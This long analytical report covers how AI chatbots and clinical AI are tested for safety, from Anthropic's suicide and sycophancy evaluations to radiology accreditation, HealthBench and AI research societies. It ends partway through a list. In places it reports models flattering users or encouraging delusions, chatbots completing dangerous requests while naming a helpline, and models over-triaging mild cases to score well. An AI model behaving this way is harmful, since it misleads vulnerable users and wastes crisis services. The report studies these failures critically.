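Anthropic already had test results to publish when it announced that it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, so the association can't have had much to do with those tests. Anthropic had previously worked closely with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. When a small AI model detects a possible crisis in a conversation on Claude's website, a banner offers the user help from ThroughLine's network.

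The priorities that IASP took from Geneva include "a clear and adequately resourced handoff to a trained person" in place of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines. This is more ambitious than a banner like Anthropic's, which offers a chat with a trained professional but depends on somebody being available to answer. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, warned at the event that AI tools often refer people to services without coordination, clinical standards or money for the extra work. A test that rewards a model for mentioning a helpline would not detect this problem.

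IASP also wants regulators to examine how whole systems work, as well as individual prompts and content. It was among the groups at the assembly that raised concerns about the technology industry's influence, so working with Anthropic has evidently not stopped it from speaking about that subject.

### How Anthropic tests Claude

Anthropic published results from three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. In a single-turn test, Claude receives one message with no earlier conversation. Some messages show a clear risk, and others are ambiguous. The test also includes harmless messages, such as a question about suicide-prevention research, to test whether the model refuses too much.

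In a multi-turn test, the user gradually reveals more over several exchanges. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing, and whether it refuses or discloses too much.

The third test starts partway through real conversations that users shared through the feedback button. In some of them, an older Claude model had responded badly. The new model reads the older model's replies as its own and has to continue the conversation. This makes it harder for the new model to change course, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already said.

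The table gives the share of appropriate responses in late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced these models, so the scores are now history.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several exchanges | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Longer tests can reveal weaknesses that single-message tests miss. Opus 4.1 scored almost as well as its successors on single messages, but it responded appropriately in barely more than half of the longer scenarios. Even a very high score can leave many failures. If 100,000 people sent a message with a clear risk, a model that responds appropriately 98.6 per cent of the time would respond inappropriately to 1,400 of them.

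Anthropic ran these tests without its usual system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website. The scores therefore reflect the model more than the product, which also has those instructions and the crisis banner. They also depend on what Anthropic considers an appropriate reply, which its in-house experts help decide. IASP could have its greatest effect by changing that standard. For example, if it persuaded Anthropic that a list of helplines is not enough, the same replies would score lower.

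Results on sycophancy varied even more with the test. Anthropic had one AI model play out dozens of exchanges with Claude and another grade the transcript. The newer models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when they had to continue real conversations in which Claude may have been flattering the user, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Anthropic attributed the difference between the two models to a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more and found that this could feel excessive. A developer that published only the first result would seem to have nearly solved the problem that Evans took to the FTC.

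### Thirty questions and thirteen clinicians

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND and his colleagues published one of the best-known independent tests in Psychiatric Services, a journal of the American Psychiatric Association, a separate society from APA. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how much a direct answer might help someone harm themselves, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or deflected in each of the 9,000 replies.

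The chatbots' responses matched the clinicians' risk ratings at the two ends of the scale. None gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the risk levels in between. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini sometimes declined to give even basic statistics.

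The test covers only part of what a clinician would do. Someone who asks a therapist a worrying question will probably get a question back, and the test has no way to give credit for that. It also used isolated questions, and the models it tested are long out of date.

### Simulated patients

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) was designed to test chatbots over whole conversations. Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers, sponsored it and made it open source. One language model plays a person with a given level of suicide risk and talks to the chatbot. Another model, the judge, uses a scoring guide to grade the transcript on whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it and directs the person to human care.

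Spring Health's researchers validated the method by having licensed clinicians independently grade simulated conversations using the same guide. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians also found the simulated users generally realistic.

This is good evidence that a machine can apply the scoring guide about as consistently as clinicians can, but it would take a study of what happens to users to show that people are safer with a chatbot that scores well. Spring Health has a commercial interest in how buyers judge mental health AI, so a validation by researchers with no tie to the company would be more convincing.

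University researchers have applied the same approach more widely. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. Emotional support was one of their strengths. The models' ranking depended on the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so developers could choose a version that makes their own model look good.

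Developers contributed to another large test, by the research group Transluce. RBC-Ukraine's *Провал захисту ШІ* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns of users' requests, which Transluce used to make more than 50,000 simulated conversations realistic. The dozens of chatbots tested reinforced delusions less often than before and almost never urged users to do anything destructive. But many still carried out indirect requests, such as writing a farewell letter, and some gave a helpline number and completed the dangerous task in the same reply, which a marker who looked only for the number would pass.

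A good score on one test means little by itself when there are so many competing tests. In The Lancet Psychiatry in July 2026, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors called for standardised safety testing because they found existing standards inconsistent.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

In January 2026, researchers at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, compared test results with real use. They first ran four published sets of test prompts on Ash and on a leading general-purpose model. Depending on the set, Ash gave harmful or enabling replies to 0.4 to 11.3 per cent of the prompts about suicide and self-injury, while the general-purpose model did so for 29 to 54.4 per cent.

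The researchers then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model flagged the ones that might involve risk, and clinicians reviewed those. In every case of suicide risk they found, the user had received crisis resources. In three conversations, or 0.015 per cent of the total, the user mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent and Ash did not respond with a crisis intervention.

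The figures of 11.3 and 0.015 per cent are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Every prompt in the test sets was dangerous, whereas most people who talk to Ash are in no danger. The researchers also reported a fairer figure, a failure rate of 0.38 per cent among flagged conversations, which is still far below Ash's worst test result. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that people who write test prompts try to trick the chatbot, which people who want help don't usually do.

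The audit doesn't establish how safe Ash is. The clinicians read only what the language model had flagged, so they would not have seen a case that both Ash and the language model missed. The researchers therefore called their figure a lower bound on failures. APA's advisory recommends a better method, in which people regularly read a representative sample of conversations, including those that software hasn't flagged. Slingshot AI was also auditing its own product, and independent researchers can't repeat the audit unless a company gives them its users' conversations.

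### When the safest score comes from overreacting

Most of these tests penalise a chatbot heavily for missing an emergency. A study published in April 2026 suggests that this norm can lead to over-triage, which means recommending more urgent care than a person needs. The AI in the study made almost no errors on psychiatric emergencies but frequently over-triaged milder cases.

In an invented example, 1,000 people describe their troubles to a chatbot, and 20 of them are in an emergency. A cautious model identifies all 20 but also sends 392 of the other 980 to emergency care. A more discriminating model identifies 19 and sends 49 of the others. On a test made up only of emergencies, the cautious model scores 100 per cent and the other 95 per cent. A developer that wants the best score will therefore release the cautious model, which catches one more emergency but raises 343 more false alarms.

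Someone could still reasonably choose the cautious model, because the person it catches might otherwise die. But the false alarms take up the time of services that Meagher described as short of money, and a teenager who gets a crisis message whenever she mentions feeling low may stop mentioning it.

The April study doesn't prove that testing caused the overreaction. Developers also fear lawsuits, and a model may be poor at judging severity. But the results fit McBain's finding that chatbots handled the extremes well and the middle badly, as one would expect if developers had concentrated on the clearest cases.

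A fairer test would include many cases of mild or moderate distress and penalise chatbots for overreacting to them. Anthropic partly does this by testing its models on harmless prompts. Its late-2025 models refused fewer than one in a thousand of these, but a student who asks about prevention research is easier to recognise as harmless than a person who is unhappy but in no danger. Writing the harder cases would require clinicians to agree on the right response. When OpenAI's clinicians graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

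## Medical societies and clinical AI

Doctors buy, use and answer for many of the AI tools in their field, which gives medical societies an influence that societies of psychologists and microbiologists lack. A radiologist may help choose the software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, use it all day, and have to explain in court why she missed a bleed. AI is furthest along in radiology. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, nearly 80 per cent of the medical AI algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared are for imaging. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a society with more than 40,000 members, can therefore press the makers of these tools by changing what hospitals expect.

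### Courts and payers

In 2026 the American College of Radiology published a guideline on AI, which it calls a practice parameter. It states that medical practices and their doctors "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they give. Doctors therefore have a personal reason to want the tools they rely on tested for faults.

Lawyers can use such guidelines in malpractice cases, though ACR tries to limit this. The preamble states that the document is educational and does not set a legal standard of care, and a footnote cites two court cases. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR standard as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging). But in a 2003 Arizona appeal, a concurring opinion called specialty societies' published guidelines useful for deciding what a doctor owed a patient. ACR suggests that doctors who depart substantially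 from its guidance consider recording their reasons in the patient's file.

Payment rules can also push providers to seek accreditation. Under a 2008 law, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for some outpatient scans only if an approved body has accredited the provider. ACR and the company RadSite both run accreditation programmes for imaging. RadSite says in its *Complimentary Webinar on AI in Clinical Decision-Making and Coverage Policy* that more than 350 payers recognise it. Providers would find an accreditation for AI equally hard to ignore if Medicare or the insurers made payment depend on it.

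### From a badge to an inspection

ACR began with a voluntary badge and is now moving towards formal accreditation.

| ACR programme | Start | What it involves | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH-AI | June 2024 | A site attests that it follows listed practices and gets a badge | 22 health systems with 965 facilities, at an early count |
| Assess-AI | Late 2024 | A registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports | 26 health systems with 171 facilities (June 2026) |
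| Practice parameter | In effect from October 2026 | A guideline on choosing, testing and monitoring AI | Any practice that chooses to follow it |
| AI accreditation | Announced December 2026 | ACR assesses how a facility runs its AI | 10 pilot sites from early 2027 |

To earn the ARCH-AI badge, a site attests that it has an oversight group, an inventory of its AI models, a process for testing them and a way to monitor them. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* also requires the site to register for Assess-AI. Sites vouch for their own compliance, a weakness shared by the 2024 federal framework for DNA suppliers, which let companies declare that they complied. Monitoring has also lagged behind the attestations. When Radiology Business counted 22 health systems in ARCH-AI, only four were fully live in the Assess-AI registry, although dozens more were signing contracts or setting it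 up.

The organisations that ACR's *ARCH-AI* lists are mostly large academic systems, such as the Mayo Clinic and Yale New Haven Health. They probably already had the data scientists and committees that the scheme calls for. A small rural hospital would have to change more to earn the badge, and would learn more from doing so.

ACR wrote the practice parameter with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), whose members work on the computer systems used in medical imaging. Members of both societies could comment on a draft until 26 September 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* (2025). ACR's Council approved the text at its 2026 annual meeting. ACR's rules require a practice parameter before it can accredit anyone, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* (2025).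 ACR expects to retire the ARCH-AI badge once accreditation is running.

### What a hospital should test

Under the practice parameter, a hospital should test a model on its own data even if the FDA has already cleared the model. Local experts first agree on what performance they will accept, including for particular groups of patients, and then measure how the model does. They can run it on a separate system that does not affect patient care, or give it to a few doctors before everyone else. The hospital keeps the results on file with the model's version, its purpose and the date it went into use. After that, the hospital tracks the model's performance and may also record how often doctors override it.

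Local testing is necessary partly because a tool that is useful in one place can raise mostly false alarms in another. Suppose a tool finds 90 per cent of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of scans without one. In an emergency department where 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. In a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 have a bleed, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly 15 per cent are right. ACR has added a calculator to its online catalogue of FDA-cleared products so that practices can estimate this for their own patients. Scanners and imaging protocols also differ between hospitals, and a calculation based on disease rates can't account for those differences.

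The parameter leaves the size of the test and the pass mark to each hospital. This is reasonable because a bone-age tool and a stroke tool need different tests and pass marks, but small tests can easily mislead. If a hospital tries the bleed detector on 200 scans, 10 of which show a bleed, and the tool finds nine, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. The hospital has confirmed that the software works on its machines but has learned little about how many bleeds it will miss.

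Assess-AI can partly solve this problem by pooling results from many sites. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) explains the method. A language model extracts the finding, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", from each radiologist's report after identifying details have been removed. The registry compares that finding with the imaging AI's result. A hospital can track its agreement rate over time, compare it with the national figure for the same kind of tool, and look up the scans where the two results differed. A sudden drop in agreement may point to a new scanner or a changed protocol that no individual radiologist would have noticed.

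Agreement between the radiologist and the AI is only a stand-in for accuracy. If both miss a small bleed, the registry records a match. The AI's answer may also sway a radiologist who sees it before writing the report, which raises the agreement rate without making either more accurate. The registry is therefore better for detecting change than for measuring how often a tool is right.

ACR also wants the people who decide on a tool to be impartial. Each practice should have a governance group with at least one doctor qualified to read the images unaided. A company that makes a model should stay out of the group's discussions about using it. The doctor who requests a new model, the "clinical champion", should not belong to the group either. However, ACR states in its attestation form for ARCH-AI that the group should include a clinical champion. A site that set up its group to earn the badge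 may now have to reorganise it to follow the guideline.

### Who carries the burden

The accreditation programme will cover governance, security, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). It will include some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. In June, Tessa Cook, who led the writing of the practice parameter, warned that accreditation takes time to build. ACR then expected its Council to approve the programme in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report on her conference talk. The pilot may therefore begin before the final vote.

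All of these programmes assess hospitals. The practice parameter asks manufacturers for clear documentation and advance notice of new versions, but only encourages them to supply more, such as the model's confidence in each answer. Keith Dreyer, the chief data science officer of ACR's Data Science Institute, told ACR that the work falls to doctors because the FDA "has not developed post-market surveillance for these algorithms". However, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, cites FDA requirements for manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Dreyer's point still holds for the individual hospital, where nobody else is checking whether the tool still works on local patients.

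Hospitals that follow the ACR guideline have a reason to ask vendors harder questions, as employers did after *Griggs*, but each hospital pays for its own testing.

In February 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists, the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, and the Society of Radiographers asked for manufacturers to bear more of the duty. They were responding to a consultation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, they called for evidence before sale, compulsory monitoring afterwards, and a clear division of responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals and professionals. They also wanted regulation to include funded training, recognised roles and protected time for staff. More staff would make monitoring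 easier but would also benefit the three bodies' members, so the regulator should ask how much of the request is necessary for safety.

Organisations other than medical societies are also competing to define good practice. URAC, an independent accreditor, began accrediting health care organisations for their use of AI in 2025. URAC (2026) reports that two of the first three to pass qualified as developers as well as users. ACR's programme for radiology facilities doesn't cover developers. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade association, wrote a national standard for validating AI that makes health predictions. In RadSite's *Virtual Roundtable to Showcase Understanding the Premarket Validation and Verification*, a specialist at the manufacturer Philips who used to co-chair the association's working group spoke of the need for "industry-driven methods".

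### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors of every specialty and brings together more than 190 state and specialty societies. In 2024 it set up an AI Specialty Collaborative of 21 societies, including ACR, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The collaborative aims to coordinate policy, educate doctors and bring their views into AI development, but it does not run tests.

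Its most practical product is the AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), which five doctors from the collaborative helped write with Manatt Health, a legal and consulting firm. The guide has questions under five headings: what the tool is for, whether its training and test data resemble the doctor's patients, what can go wrong, how well it performs, and how it fits into daily work. It also lists warning signs, such as a vendor who claims "no notable biases" but has no results for separate groups of patients.

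The specialists' examples are more useful than the general questions. A dermatologist should find out whether a skin cancer tool works on the scalp, hands and mucous membranes. In emergency medicine, the guide recommends favouring sensitivity, because a missed critical case can be worse than a false alarm. For psychiatry, it describes a user who unexpectedly reveals suicidal thoughts to a tool, and advises doctors to confirm that clinicians helped develop and test the tool's safeguards.

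The AMA explicitly lets each doctor decide how much risk is appropriate, so its guide has no pass mark. Doctors also depend on the vendor for most of the answers. A doctor who learns that a stroke tool's makers never tested it in a community hospital can refuse to buy it, but can't easily run that test herself.

In April 2026 the AMA wrote to three congressional groups about chatbots that people use for mental health. It asked Congress to stop chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians, and from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review. According to the AMA's summary of the letters, developers would also have to detect signs of self-harm, monitor safety continuously and report harmful events. Much of this overlaps with earlier requests from the American Psychological Association, which emphasised independent testing before release more than the AMA did. The AMA relied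 on regulators to decide which chatbots count as medical devices.

In 2025 the AMA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, declined a resolution calling for a framework for evidence-based medicine in AI. According to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025), ACR supported the resolution, but the delegates thought existing policies already covered it. In June 2026 they adopted several policies on evidence and audits, most of which commit the AMA to work it has yet to do. The table draws on Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

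| Subject | Position adopted in June 2026 | Still to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that advise doctors | Doctors need enough information to judge the evidence behind the advice | The AMA is to develop standards for validation with specialty societies, regulators and developers |
| Insurers' tools for deciding coverage | AI must not replace a physician's review | Legislators or regulators would have to require audits |
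| AI-written medical notes | Training before use is "highly recommended" | Employers and doctors must arrange it |
| AI that acts with little supervision | It should work under the treating physician and have auditable evidence of safety | The AMA is to lobby for legislation and study whether such AI should need a licence |

The audits would apply to AI that insurers use to approve or deny care. An insurer would need one at least every year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines changed materially. The auditor would check that the tool reflected current guidelines. Medical societies write many of those guidelines, so they would in effect set the standard for the audits. If a society revised its advice on who needs a heart scan, for example, every insurer that used AI for those decisions would have to show that its tool reflected the new advice.

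Doctors have an interest in this proposal because they lose income when insurers refuse to pay. In an AMA survey, 61 per cent of doctors were concerned that AI was leading to more denials. Patients share some of that interest, but they also pay premiums, which rise if insurers approve care that does little good. An auditor chosen by neither doctors nor insurers would be easier to trust.

### A seat in the coalition

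The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS) has had an AI task force since 2023, co-led by the head of ACR and the head of informatics at the American Academy of Family Physicians. Much of the task force's work concerns societies' own use of AI, for example in publishing and office systems. But CMSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Specialty Societies* also describes the council as an "active partner" of the Coalition for Health AI, and says the council ensures that specialty societies are represented in the coalition's new working groups.

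The coalition brings together academic health systems and other organisations that want common practices for AI in medicine, and it has released a draft guide to checking AI throughout its life cycle. A society with a place in a working group can object to a weak test before the text is final. However, CMSS does not cite any test that its participation changed.

Technology firms also belong to the coalition, and critics object that they are helping to write the rules for their own products. One reply is that developers know how their models fail and have information that hospitals need. Psychologists accepted a similar argument when they let test publishers advise on the *Standards*. This is a good reason to consult companies, but a weak one for letting them decide what counts as passing. ACR's rule for hospitals seeks information from manufacturers but excludes them from discussions about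 their own models. Removing companies from the coalition wouldn't completely end their influence, since some also pay doctors who lead societies or write guidelines.

### OpenAI's doctors

Radiology tools reach patients through hospitals, but anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for questions about health and wellness. They can do so without going through any step that a medical society controls. OpenAI tests its models by working directly with a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample replies.

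The main public test of clinical AI is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians. A language model generated most of its 5,000 conversations from material that physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical benchmarks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* credits the physicians with helping to create them. Physicians then wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following.

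Each criterion is worth a number of points, and a reply loses points for harmful statements. A grading model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the reply's points divided by the maximum possible. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has crushing chest pain, and the reply can earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for explaining the possible causes clearly. One chatbot only tells him to call an ambulance. Another asks good questions and explains the causes well but never mentions an ambulance. Both score 10 out of 20, though only the first might save his life. An average over thousands of conversations can hide such differences, so OpenAI also looks at the worst of several replies to the same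 question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reported that scores fell by a third on this measure and that models were still unreliable in emergencies.

At the launch, OpenAI's o3 led with 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for its GPT-4o of August 2024. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a harder test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Outside that workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, only slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0. Most of OpenAI's apparent lead therefore came from testing its model in the workspace and Claude without one. By July the newer GPT-5.6 Sol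 had reached 60.5, but LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, warns against comparing this with Anthropic's figures because the two companies score the test differently.

The doctors' low marks don't show that they would treat patients worse. Doctors rarely write long chat replies, and a scoring guide that rewards completeness favours a model that can produce one in seconds. In a separate comparison that OpenAI reported in June, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of other physicians and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. This is better evidence because people did the judging, but they judged written answers rather than patient outcomes.

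### What a society could have added

Medical societies know how to handle disagreement between doctors. Only 34 of HealthBench's criteria belong to its "consensus" set, which several physicians validated and which covers critical matters such as when to send someone to emergency care. For most of the rest, a model's score on a conversation depends on what the physicians who wrote the criteria for it thought important. A society's guideline panel would have had to debate such choices and defend them to its members.

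A society could also have said what score is good enough. Nobody can tell from a mark of 60 whether a chatbot is safe for a parent with a feverish baby. Paediatricians could name the errors that should fail a model however well it does elsewhere. Alex Ruani, a researcher on health misinformation, complained in 2025 that developers had no agreed benchmarks for preventing harm. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. The chatbot suggested sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. A long, well-written reply could contain that advice and still earn many points for its other qualities.

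Independent testing is harder for OpenAI to provide by itself, because it designed HealthBench, chose the doctors, provided the grading model and announced its own models' results. It also published the test data, which lets others check its work but means that later models may be trained on the questions. ACR is a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade AI-written reports on unreleased images. ACR also plans to add report-writing models to Assess-AI. OpenAI monitors ChatGPT in use and reports that the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71 per cent in two months. It did not publish the share itself, and outsiders have no registry in which to look it up.

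A medical society would bring its own bias to tests that compare doctors with AI. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" because it holds that AI should support human decisions, not replace them, so it would find it hard to judge impartially if a chatbot began to outperform its members. An American society would also struggle to match the 49 languages that OpenAI's physicians cover.

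Another difficulty is that medical societies write guidelines more slowly than companies replace models. ACR's guideline took effect more than a year after its public draft, while OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's free model within two months in spring 2026. But the errors that a doctor would never accept change much more slowly than the models do. A society could list those errors, revise the list every few years, and leave others to keep producing new conversations that test for them.

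## AI researchers' own societies, and the Royal Society

AI researchers' societies have members inside the companies that build the models, which should give them more influence over testing than other professional societies have. But their broadest reports on AI's risks exist because particular society presidents wanted them, and their strictest rules apply only to research papers, which developers don't have to write.

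### A panel that expected little danger

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, commissioned a study of the field's long-term dangers. The president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the study's panel of 25 with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to respond to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider whether research guidelines would help.

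The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources). In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the comparison with the 1975 meeting too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, soon after learning to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

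Overall, the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to explain to the public why they were comfortable, but the chairs' 2009 report does not give those reasons.

The members did agree that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. This was the closest they came to asking for tests, and they did not specify what to test, who should test it or what result would be good enough. Another subgroup worried about criminals using AI. Its members knew of no such attacks, but they could imagine malware that learned about its victims over a long time and then acted in secret. They wanted research on defences to begin before anyone found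 evidence of such crimes.

Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI and struck the researchers as alarmist. Five years later many of them felt differently, mainly because computer vision had finally begun to work. The panel had no plan for tracking such progress in the technology.

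A book reprinted the chairs' report three years later, still as an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and AAAI's web page about the panel offers no final version. The panel's more lasting result was a programme at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the panel's questions would be hard to settle in one sitting, so in early 2014 he proposed a century-long programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. A standing committee appoints a new study panel every five years. The programme's suggested subjects include how to verify that an autonomous system behaves safely and how people might lose control of AI. Horvitz, a former president of AAAI, chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host.

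### The second panel

AAAI's next presidential panel on the field's future reported in March 2025, sixteen years after Asilomar. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then finishing her term as president, picked 24 experienced researchers, seven of whom had served on the first panel. They worked with her from summer 2024, mostly through monthly calls. None of the panellists listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer, though Google staff contributed to two chapters.

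The AAAI (2025) report has 17 chapters, one of them on evaluation. In her introduction, Rossi explains why testing has become more important. Engineers used to design a system to have certain properties and then check that it had them. Researchers now spend more time on behaviours that emerge from training without being specified in advance, so they can learn what a model does only by experiment. The field therefore needs well-designed benchmarks, good test methods and sound ways of drawing conclusions from results. This diagnosis is reasonable, but developers could accept it without changing their tests.

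The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and about 20 per cent were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55 per cent, or roughly 260 people, chose reasoning. Of these, 72 per cent rated explainability and verifiability as very important, but only 37 per cent thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. In the report's assessment, most scientists don't expect the problems of factual accuracy and trustworthiness to be solved soon.

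These figures come from people who volunteered to answer, so they may not represent AAAI's members, and they are weak evidence of what developers' staff think. The report presents its findings as the panel members' opinions, so they carry less weight than a position statement. Later that year, some panellists began a series of video discussions of selected chapters, starting with artificial general intelligence, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

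Each panel depended heavily on one person. Horvitz and Rossi each decided that there should be a study, and Rossi describes inviting the panel's members herself. A president can act quickly, without waiting for a divided membership to agree, but a successor with other interests can let the subject drop. Stanford's programme has a study due every five years, whoever is in charge.

### What a conference can require

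Conferences have a steadier influence because researchers need them every year. The best known in AI is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A nonprofit foundation, not a membership society, runs it, but it can set conditions for publication as a society's journal does. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that the conference drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024 and more than 25,000 submissions in 2025.

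Three of its practices affect testing. A reproducibility checklist asks authors about what others would need to repeat their work, such as code, data and training settings. An ethics review considers the harm a paper might do. The datasets and benchmarks track, which Bommasani calls the first of its kind, lets researchers publish a careful test without inventing a new model.

Suppose a team runs its model three times on a benchmark, scores 71, 74 and 80, and wants to report 80. If the conference's checklist asks how many times the team ran the test and how much the results varied, the team has to disclose that the average was 75. A developer that reports 80 in a system card doesn't have to answer that question, because a system card isn't a conference submission. The most a conference can do is reject a paper, and a company can release a model without publishing one.

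Conference rules can still affect developers indirectly. A benchmark from the NeurIPS track may end up in a system card, and researchers used to reporting every run may keep doing so at work. Peer review misses a lot even in conference papers, though, as the lack of error bars in Bean and colleagues' sample showed. It is unclear from that sample how much worse the papers would have been without rules.

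### Which tests deserve trust

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants NeurIPS to go further. His 2025 paper divides the scientific work behind good policy into producing evidence, gathering it, and agreeing on what it shows. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gathers it. But Bommasani found no established process for reaching agreement, and NeurIPS had no role in reaching it at the time.

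Bommasani's first example is the choice of evaluations. Lawmakers increasingly write tests into their rules, as when the European Union requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", but experts haven't agreed on which tests qualify. Bommasani suggests that experts could work out which evaluations are valid and reliable enough to trust, and how much each costs to run. They might also find that they can't agree on any test for some risks. He gives biosecurity as an example, writing several months after SecureBio published its virology test. A high score on that test worries many people, but specialists have not jointly endorsed it or any other test as the right measure of the danger.

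Bommasani's other example is the threshold that determines which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report red-teaming results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but researchers disagree about how well it indicates risk. Data on how people use a model might indicate risk better but would be harder to collect.

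The model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from a range of disciplines, regions and institutions. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter, and may describe the competing interpretations. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

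Bommasani proposes three cheap pilots to find out whether NeurIPS should take on this role:

- A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year at first, would publish surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence.
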